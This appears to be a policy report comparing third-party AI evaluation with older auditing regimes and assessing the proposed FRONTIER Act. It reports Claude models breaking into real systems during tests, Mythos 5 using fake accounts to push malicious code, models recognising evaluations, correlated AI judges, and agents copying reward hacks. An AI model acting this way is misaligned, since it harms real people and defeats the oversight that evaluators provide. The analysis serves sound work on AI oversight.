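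In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, and these revealed a fourth break-in, from January. The company noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, so METR's request for evidence helped to expose the error before METR had examined the transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

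All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. One faulty set-up can therefore mislead everyone who relies on the same supplier. In the wider search, Anthropic also used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. This was probably the only practical way to read so many, but a model may have the same blind spots as the model it is checking.

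The most worrying shared error would come from models that recognise a test and behave better during it. If five evaluators each have an independent, even chance of noticing a dangerous tendency, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. But if they all use the same kind of test, and there is a 40% chance that the model recognises it and hides the tendency, they will all miss it at least 40% of the time, however many evaluators use that kind of test.

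There are possible signs of a similar failure in AI oversight. In its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that models' awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also found some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether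 this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated.

The disagreement is encouraging in one respect, because it shows that the institute does not simply copy Anthropic's conclusions. METR agreed that the risk from misalignment was low, but its judgment was less independent because its reviewers had only Anthropic's report to work from. They could find flaws in the argument, but they could not easily discover a relevant fact that Anthropic had overlooked.

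### Little penalty for being wrong: plausible

AI evaluators in the United States have no overseer comparable to the PCAOB. Their contracts are usually private, so outsiders cannot tell what the evaluators would owe for a mistake.

Reputation could still discipline evaluators. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and methods as possible, so that outside scientists can tell which ones are competent and developers find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. She also thinks companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. An evaluator that endorses a vague claim is unlikely to be proved wrong, and heavy redaction makes its work even harder to judge.

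Public criticism does not always hurt a checker's business. In January 2026, less than a year after *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticized Chatbot Arena, investors valued the company behind it at $1.7 billion. The British institute, by contrast, published a report on its own incident. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as it normally did in such tests, but has since ended that practice.

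This pattern is plausible but has not been observed. No outside evaluator is known to have cleared a model that then caused a disaster, so nobody has seen what penalty the evaluator would face.

### Has the industry shaped the rules?

AI companies try to influence policy. OpenAI spent $1.76 million lobbying the US federal government in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry exerts influence. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 13 advocacy, and ten influence over academic research. Many of the experts feared that the result would be weak regulation or none, the kind of capture that Carpenter and Moss call corrosive. But the interviews, like Olney's letter about the railroads, record what informed people believe and do not show that any rule changed.

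A stronger case of possible regulatory capture comes from Europe. In 2023 *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose AI systems as high-risk by default. The European Parliament's later draft did not classify them that way. OpenAI acted deliberately and the outcome was one it wanted, but this does not show that the lobbying caused the outcome or that the outcome harmed the public. Carpenter and Moss would require evidence of both.

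Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is harder to classify. Mowshowitz describes a draft bill the company circulated in Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. In his view, it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Anthropic also wrote to Congress that the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that letter. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled both better. He also pointed out that it had supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

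AI companies do not all want the same rules, which makes capture by the industry as a whole harder to show. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a new political fund with more than $100 million that opposed strict state regulation. Six months later Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger rules. Capture is plausible on this evidence, but nobody has established it.

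People also move between developers and checkers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and helped write its October review, used to work at OpenAI. So did Paul Christiano, who founded the research group from which METR emerged and later led safety work at the American government's institute. Their experience helps a checker understand how developers work, but they may also have friends at their former employer or hope to return to it.

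Kempf tested for such effects among rating analysts, but AI evaluators have published far too few verdicts for a similar study. METR names the people who wrote its October review. If other evaluators did the same, researchers could eventually compare each reviewer's judgements with later findings and with where the reviewer went to work next.

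## Where does the comparison between AI and the older cases break down?

An AI model differs from a bond, an airliner or a drug in ways that affect how well anyone can check it. Some of these differences strengthen the warnings from the older cases, while others weaken them or allow remedies that the earlier checkers did not have.

### Audits that expire within weeks

The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967, and Boeing was still amending that certificate half a century later. AI developers replace their products much faster. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, describing the tests it ran before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, followed by one for Sonnet 5 three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 on 24 July, and one for Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

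Anthropic's August risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July, nine days before Opus 5 came out. On 5 November, nearly four months after that cutoff, METR published its verdict on the report's section about automated research. METR may well have been right about the July models, but Anthropic had released several newer ones by then.

New evidence can also change an assessment even if the model stays the same. Anthropic first judged that Fable 5 posed very low risk from misalignment. By September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because the break-ins during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

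Rapid AI releases leave outside checkers little time. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days to test an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a new review, while auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, less often. The 737 MAX supports this idea, because Boeing's analysis of a sensor failure no longer described the aircraft after the company redesigned MCAS. Auditors need to hear about changes even more with AI, where a change of that size can come every few weeks.

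### A short record of harm

Investors could compare Moody's corporate bond ratings with decades of defaults, but frontier AI has no similar record. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR based some of its confidence on the weeks that people had already used the model without a major incident. A few weeks of use provide little evidence about rare disasters. A model that would cause one catastrophe a year on average would still have an 83% chance of getting through its first ten weeks without one.

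In this respect AI models resemble mortgage securities, which were backed by untested kinds of loan, more than corporate bonds. The rating agencies' decent record with corporate bonds is therefore a poor reason to trust AI evaluators. Evaluators could build a record sooner by predicting less serious incidents, such as unauthorised actions during tests, and publishing how often they were right.

### Experts who are still finding out

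Boeing's engineers understood MCAS well enough for one of them to spot its main weakness. An AI developer's staff know how they trained a model, but they have to run tests to find out how it behaves, and even then they may not know what the results mean. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to conclude from it.

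The MAX case shows why a checker should not rely on the manufacturer's knowledge, and this lesson applies more strongly to AI. Congress responded in 2020 by making disclosure compulsory, but that remedy is weaker for AI because a developer cannot disclose a fault it has not found. A checker therefore needs the skill and access to look for faults itself.

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing regimes, including those for airliners, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the checking where the risks were severe or uncertain, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. Stein and colleagues recommend direct government involvement in the most safety-critical AI tests, and estimate very roughly that the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff for it. Their comparison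 shows who does the checking in each industry but does not measure how well they do it.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Checkers usually assume that a product behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Volkswagen broke that assumption by selling about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that turned the emissions controls fully on only during official tests, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software recognised a test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, as Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* explains. During a test, these readings closely followed the official procedure.

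The laboratory readings of Volkswagen's emissions were accurate, but they did not show how the cars behaved on the road. Regulators began to investigate after researchers at West Virginia University, working with a non-profit group, raised questions about the cars' emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. The Environmental Protection Agency then told manufacturers that it would add tests to look for software like Volkswagen's (Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015)).

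AI models can often recognise tests too. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of both tests and real use and asked which were which. The models' scores correspond to picking out the test from a pair of records, one of each kind, between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. These results do not show how often models notice a test without being asked, or whether they then behave differently.

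Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for misalignment, found no serious misalignment in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. According to Anthropic, Apollo therefore declined to give a formal assessment and said its work should not count as evidence for or against the model being misaligned. Rating agencies had less reason to admit such doubts, because they typically collected their full fee only if they issued a rating.

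Volkswagen's software was deliberate, so large penalties might deter another carmaker from copying it. A model could learn to behave better in tests without anyone at the company intending it, and penalties would do less to prevent that. Surprise checks like those in Gujarat also lose some value, because a model may recognise an unannounced test from its content. Measuring behaviour in ordinary use, which exposed Volkswagen, is still a good remedy. But outsiders can test a car on a public road, while only the developer can see the records of most AI use.

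### When the checker is another AI model

People cannot read millions of transcripts, so developers and evaluators use AI models to review other models' work. A reviewer from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the model it reviews. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether the same company had made them.

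A reviewer that shares a model's mistake will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge cannot give credit for a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine models graded other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's, the higher its grade, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the similar models were better, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Alibaba model marked 71%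 of the answers from a small model in its own family correct, and 67% of those from a Meta model. Yet the small Alibaba model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 41% to the Meta model's 51%.

Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one statement followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

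*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were worth only 2.2 judges. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost exactly the same as its best member alone, when nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%.

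Other panels have produced similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten AI judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. These studies used questions with short answers, so the figures may not apply to spotting dangerous behaviour in a long transcript.

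Moody's and S&P also looked more independent than they were. They used different estimates of default correlation, but both badly underestimated how many loans would fail together if house prices fell nationwide. Agreement between AI checkers deserves at least as much suspicion, and more if models' mistakes keep becoming more alike as the models improve. But researchers can measure models' shared errors in advance by testing them on questions with known answers. The agencies' shared error became obvious only when borrowers defaulted. Kim and colleagues recommend using such questions to calibrate each AI checker for each model it assesses.

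Simple favouritism may be easier to fix. Anthropic tested whether its models graded a transcript more leniently when told that Claude had written it. Two older models were measurably more lenient, but for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 the difference was less than 0.2 points out of ten. But a model that doesn't favour its own family can still miss the same problems that other models in the family miss.

### Cheating that spreads

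AI agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study whether cheating can spread among them. The agents received programming problems in which one of the automatic tests wrongly rejected correct code. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault.

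When agents using one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated when they could see that the automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading among AI agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected ones stayed in the team's shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to two after a second. But if the check had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

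Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so it is unclear how often agents copy cheats in ordinary work. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted one. The habit also did not always last, since none of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on a second problem.

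Rejecting an unsafe aircraft does not make other aircraft less safe. In a team of AI agents, though, others might copy a rejected cheat if they see it, so a checker may also have to hide it from them or attach a warning. An evaluator that tests agents only one at a time could miss this problem. Credit ratings offer a partial parallel. Moody's and S&P each enlarged their AAA layers to bring them closer to the other's, although the agencies had fees at stake.

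### What makes software easier to check

Each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate because even a well-designed one can leave the factory with four bolts missing. Copies of an AI model are identical, which largely removes this problem. But the software around a model can still vary, as it did in Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests, so checkers need to examine the set-up as well as the model.

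Because copies of a model are identical, an evaluator can also test one model as many times as its budget allows. A drug trial with a few thousand patients will probably miss a side effect that kills one user in 10,000. An evaluator who runs 30,000 tests on a model has a 95% chance of seeing an equally rare fault at least once. This weakens the lesson from drug review that rare harms can be found only after widespread use, but only if the tests resemble real use closely enough to trigger the fault.

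Testers can save a complete record of each AI test, and a second checker can repeat the test on the same model. This makes the main remedy from Gujarat, repeating a random sample of the checker's work, much more practical. Engineers there had to return to a chimney days or weeks later, when the plant's emissions might have changed. Li and colleagues released their software and data so others could repeat their tests on new models, but developers do not always make repeat testing possible. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depended on Anthropic's internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use, and that other leading developers have similar practices.

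Automation also reduces the staff time each check takes. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had too few engineers to review everything, but a small evaluator can have AI models read every transcript. This reduces the disadvantage of having few staff but doesn't remove it, because models share errors. People would still need to read a random sample, including transcripts that the AI reviewers had passed.

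Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a public regulator could assign a permanent team to each. Stein and colleagues expect public bodies to cope better with a concentrated industry, where they need less flexibility. But having so few potential clients worsens the old conflict of interest for a private auditor that developers pay. Losing one of five clients could cost the auditor a fifth of its income, so it would have even more reason to be lenient than a credit rating agency that feared losing one large bank.

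## Would the proposed AI audit laws repeat the old mistakes?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill in Congress, the largest developers would hire the organisations that check them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). AI legislation was still largely stalled at the end of November, though that could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The current Congress also ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill unless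 Congress passes it in the next few weeks.

### What the auditors would judge

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would create two kinds of audit. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they had followed it. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to assess AI developers. The IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, since a developer can comply fully with a weak framework that it wrote itself.

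However, the standard is loose because it accepts safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $500 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. On a simple reading, an IVO could pass the model even if it saw a 40% chance of catastrophe, because the expected loss would be only $400 billion. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree about such figures, and the more IVOs disagree, the more a client gains by shopping for a lenient one.

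### Who chooses the checker

For the annual audit, neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The bill doesn't apply these two rules to IVOs. It requires the Commerce Department to write conflict-of-interest rules for them within 180 days, and to license only applicants that have shown they are independent of the AI industry.

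A fixed fee is better than the rating agencies' arrangement, but an IVO that is sure of this year's fee may still worry about losing next year's. Suppose an IVO earns $20 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the work for five more years. If a harsh report has a 50% chance of ending the relationship, writing it would cost the IVO an average of $50 million in lost fees. The bill doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO or require it to change IVOs after a set number of years. It also doesn't expressly stop an IVO from selling consulting to the developer, as Andersen did at Enron. The department could fill these gaps with rules, but a later administration could repeal those rules.

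A developer could also shop for an IVO without asking anyone for a verdict. Each IVO must give the department a plan describing its tests and methods. A developer that learned the plans' contents could hire the IVO whose methods suited it best, much as issuers only had to notice which rating model was easiest to satisfy. The department must find every part of a plan adequate before it grants a licence, a power over methods that the SEC lacks over rating agencies. But IVOs could still compete to do no more than the minimum the department will accept.

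Developers would find it much harder to hide an unfavorable report. An IVO must send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, and the developer must publish a redacted version within 30 days. The department can review redactions it considers too broad. Developers would have less influence than they do under today's private contracts, but they could still argue with an IVO over a draft because the rule covers only the submitted report.

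### Access, timing and shared mistakes

The bill does more to address checkers' dependence on the developer's knowledge. An IVO could demand unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff, and its report would have to describe any limits on what it saw. A developer that refused access could be fined up to $1 million a day, because each day counts as a separate violation, or up to $365 million for a year. An IVO would still need to know what to ask for, and would have to find for itself any fault the developer missed.

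IVOs must report at least every six months, but developers don't need their approval to release a model. This avoids the kind of deadline that caused drug approvals to bunch together, but it also means a dangerous model could be in use for months before an IVO reports on it. Two clauses reduce that risk. An IVO that decides an earlier finding no longer holds must say so within seven days, which is close to Brundage and colleagues' proposal for audits that lapse. The department can also order an extra assessment after an incident or a major change to a model, or to reproduce an earlier result. However, the bill doesn't require it to recheck a random sample of IVOs' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

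IVOs could all make the same mistake. The bill lets them subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, and if several IVOs hired the same one, one faulty test could mislead them all. Something similar happened when an outside partner's set-up connected Anthropic's cybersecurity tests to the real internet. The department must revoke an IVO's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete, but the bill doesn't require IVOs to use different methods from one another.

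### What an IVO could lose

An IVO would have a strong reason to fear for its licence, because the department would have to revoke it if safeguards the IVO had approved turned out to be inadequate. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer was at fault for not carrying it out. The department could act before a disaster occurred. In practice it might hesitate, because revoking one of three or four licences would leave some developers without an IVO. Regulators have had the same difficulty with the Big Four since Andersen collapsed.

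The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries that resulted from an IVO's wilful misconduct. Victims would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and nobody could sue an IVO over such a catastrophe for carelessness or damaged property. In Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory market, liability did far more than competition or reputation to make sellers honest.

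The case for the immunity is that an organisation the size of METR could not pay for a catastrophe, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Full liability might leave no IVOs at all. Rating agencies reacted in a similar way when Congress made them liable in 2010, by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. But Congress could cap the liability instead of removing it, for example by making a negligent IVO repay several years of fees.

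If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days or, after a formal finding, for renewable periods of 90 days. The government's willingness to act may matter as much as the audit, since honest audits in Gujarat mainly changed the behavior of plants that the regulator was prepared to punish.

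### How other designs compare

| Design | Who vets the checkers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department licenses IVOs | A developer can replace a strict IVO |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Nobody licenses them | An auditor has no licence to lose |
| Connecticut's pilot | A state department may approve up to five IVOs | Companies with the most to hide can stay out |
| California's SB 813 (failed) | The state attorney general would have accredited them | A lenient verdict would have brought protection from lawsuits |
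| Anthropic's October draft | They register and certify themselves | Evaluators could win business by being lenient |
| OpenAI's proposal | No government licence | The developer retains its own auditor |

Illinois is the only one of these states to make audits compulsory. Its law requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state does not license or oversee the auditors. The FRONTIER Act would probably override the Illinois audits before they had produced much evidence. The June discussion draft would have restricted state laws for only three years, but the bill introduced in July sets no time limit.

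The Connecticut and California bills make approval more valuable to developers than the FRONTIER Act does. Connecticut's IVO certificate would help a company defend itself in court, and California's SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits. Companies would want these benefits whether or not the certificate was accurate, just as regulated investors wanted AAA ratings. An IVO's approval under the FRONTIER Act would bring no such protection, although the law would guarantee IVOs customers.

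The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress also barred developers from making an evaluator's pay depend on the result. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. But the department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the draft doesn't let the department set standards for evaluators, but thinks it improves on the FRONTIER Act in a few respects, including its rules on companies' security.

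In June Anthropic had proposed a stricter framework, described in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, that called for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against evaluator shopping. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs as saying that the October draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the draft that would override state laws.

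Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, considers OpenAI's proposal the weakest of the three it compared. Fathom says that under this proposal a federal centre would set the methods for audits but not the safety standard models must meet, and the government could advise against a release but not block it. Fathom's account is not neutral, because it is comparing rival proposals to its own design.

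### The breast implants that passed inspection

The European Union has long relied on private companies, known as notified bodies, to certify medical devices and other products. National governments authorise these companies, but manufacturers choose and pay them. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired one of them, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, to certify its breast implants. For years PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone unapproved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's quality system and paperwork, but it announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants.

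TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too, and French and German courts disagreed about whether it was liable. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on signs of a problem. As with the 737 MAX, the rules let a checker miss the most important fact. EU rules now require unannounced inspections of device makers at least once every five years.

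The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies for some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric tools, while a public body, the AI Office, supervises general-purpose models. Because the FRONTIER Act gives IVOs access "upon request", a developer could tidy its records between the request and the visit, as PIP did. Standing access to internal systems, which Anthropic recently gave six METR employees, would make that harder.

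### The argument over private verifiers

The idea of licensed private verifiers comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who calls it "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. Hadfield and Ball argue that governments know less about AI than the companies building it, and that fixed rules soon become outdated. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology, and that competition should push them to keep their standards current.

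The Institute for Law and AI disagrees. Its essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, first published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, objects that developers would typically select and pay their verifiers, who would then have a reason to be lenient. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever judges the risk also has money at stake. Charlie Bullock, who works at the institute, similarly criticized Anthropic's draft, saying that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

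Each side has interests at stake. A member of Fathom wrote in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, that the federal proposal built on a model Fathom's own people had developed. Hadfield and Ball also have their own ideas to defend. Developers prefer a checker they can replace. The institute sells neither audits nor insurance, but insurers would gain a great deal from a law that made developers buy cover. Fortune (2026) lists Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business, among the funders of AVERI, the non-profit that Miles Brundage founded to promote AI audits.

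Governments are short of expertise, as the supporters say, but licensing doesn't avoid the problem. The Commerce Department has to decide whether every part of an IVO's technical plan is adequate before licensing it, and later whether its methods are out of date. If the department cannot judge these things, its licence gives little assurance that the IVO is competent.

The critics have the better argument about competition. Competition tends to give customers what they want, as the contrast between Fitch and Egan-Jones suggested, and under the FRONTIER Act the customer is the developer. Fathom partly concedes the point, since it thinks that checks on catastrophic risks should be compulsory and that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better than compulsory checks.

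### Would insurance work better?

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler company began insuring and inspecting boilers in 1866. Boilers exploded often enough for an insurer to learn which precautions worked, but frontier AI has no comparable record of losses.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot see which models their customers use, how they govern them or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never developed the means to verify customers' security. This evidence mostly concerns businesses that use AI. An insurer that covered only a few AI developers could inspect each more closely, but it would need the same experts as an IVO.

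Insurance also covers only part of a very large loss. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year, but the developer's policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected harm to the public is $1 billion a year, while the insurer expects to lose $10 million and would have little reason to spend more than that each year on preventing the accident. The insurer would still have more money at stake than an IVO with legal immunity.

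Insurers can misjudge the risk of rare disasters even when their own survival depends on getting it right. Before 2008, the American insurer AIG spent years collecting fees for protection against losses on CDOs while the risk seemed remote. When the housing market fell, it needed a government rescue. Competition could tempt insurers of AI developers to take on risks that seem remote in the same way, and a developer that could choose its insurer would probably prefer one that asked few questions.

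### Changing who picks and who pays

Congress could keep most of the FRONTIER Act and let the Commerce Department assign an IVO to each developer. A developer could then no longer punish a harsh report by hiring a different IVO. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for assigning IVOs, although it changed other things too. But an IVO sure of its share of the work might become careless, as critics of the similar plan for rating agencies warned, and its staff might still hope for jobs at the developer. Officials could also use their power over assignments to reward or punish particular companies, though drawing the IVO at random from a licensed list would reduce that risk.

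A compulsory levy on developers could pay for these assessments. The PCAOB already has one, and the FDA's user fees show that an industry can fund a lot of checking. But drug makers gained a say in the FDA's goals by repeatedly negotiating those fees, and AI developers would likely gain similar influence. A handful of companies would pay most of the levy, so they could bargain together more easily than drug makers do. Congress could avoid regular renewals, and the negotiations that come with them, by making the levy permanent. The levy would achieve much less if developers still chose their own IVOs.

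Government scientists could instead test the most dangerous capabilities themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a public body can find serious misbehaviour in a leading model, and that its own tests can cause harm. In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share some models with the government before release, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Developers can decline to take part, and even a compulsory scheme would depend on politicians to fund enough staff. Government testing is better suited to secret subjects such as biological weapons than to a developer's everyday conduct, which would need monitoring all year.

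Private IVOs would also need someone to inspect their work. Lamoreaux's study of foreign auditors suggests that such inspections help, but an overseer can lose its leaders and part of its budget within a year, as the PCAOB recently did. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would oversee IVOs. It could obtain an IVO's full reports and supporting records on request, but the bill's only fee covers registering developers, not overseeing IVOs. Congress could require the department to rerun a random sample of each IVO's tests and publish how often the results differed. This would cost far less than a second full assessment and would let outsiders compare IVOs without waiting for one to miss a catastrophe.
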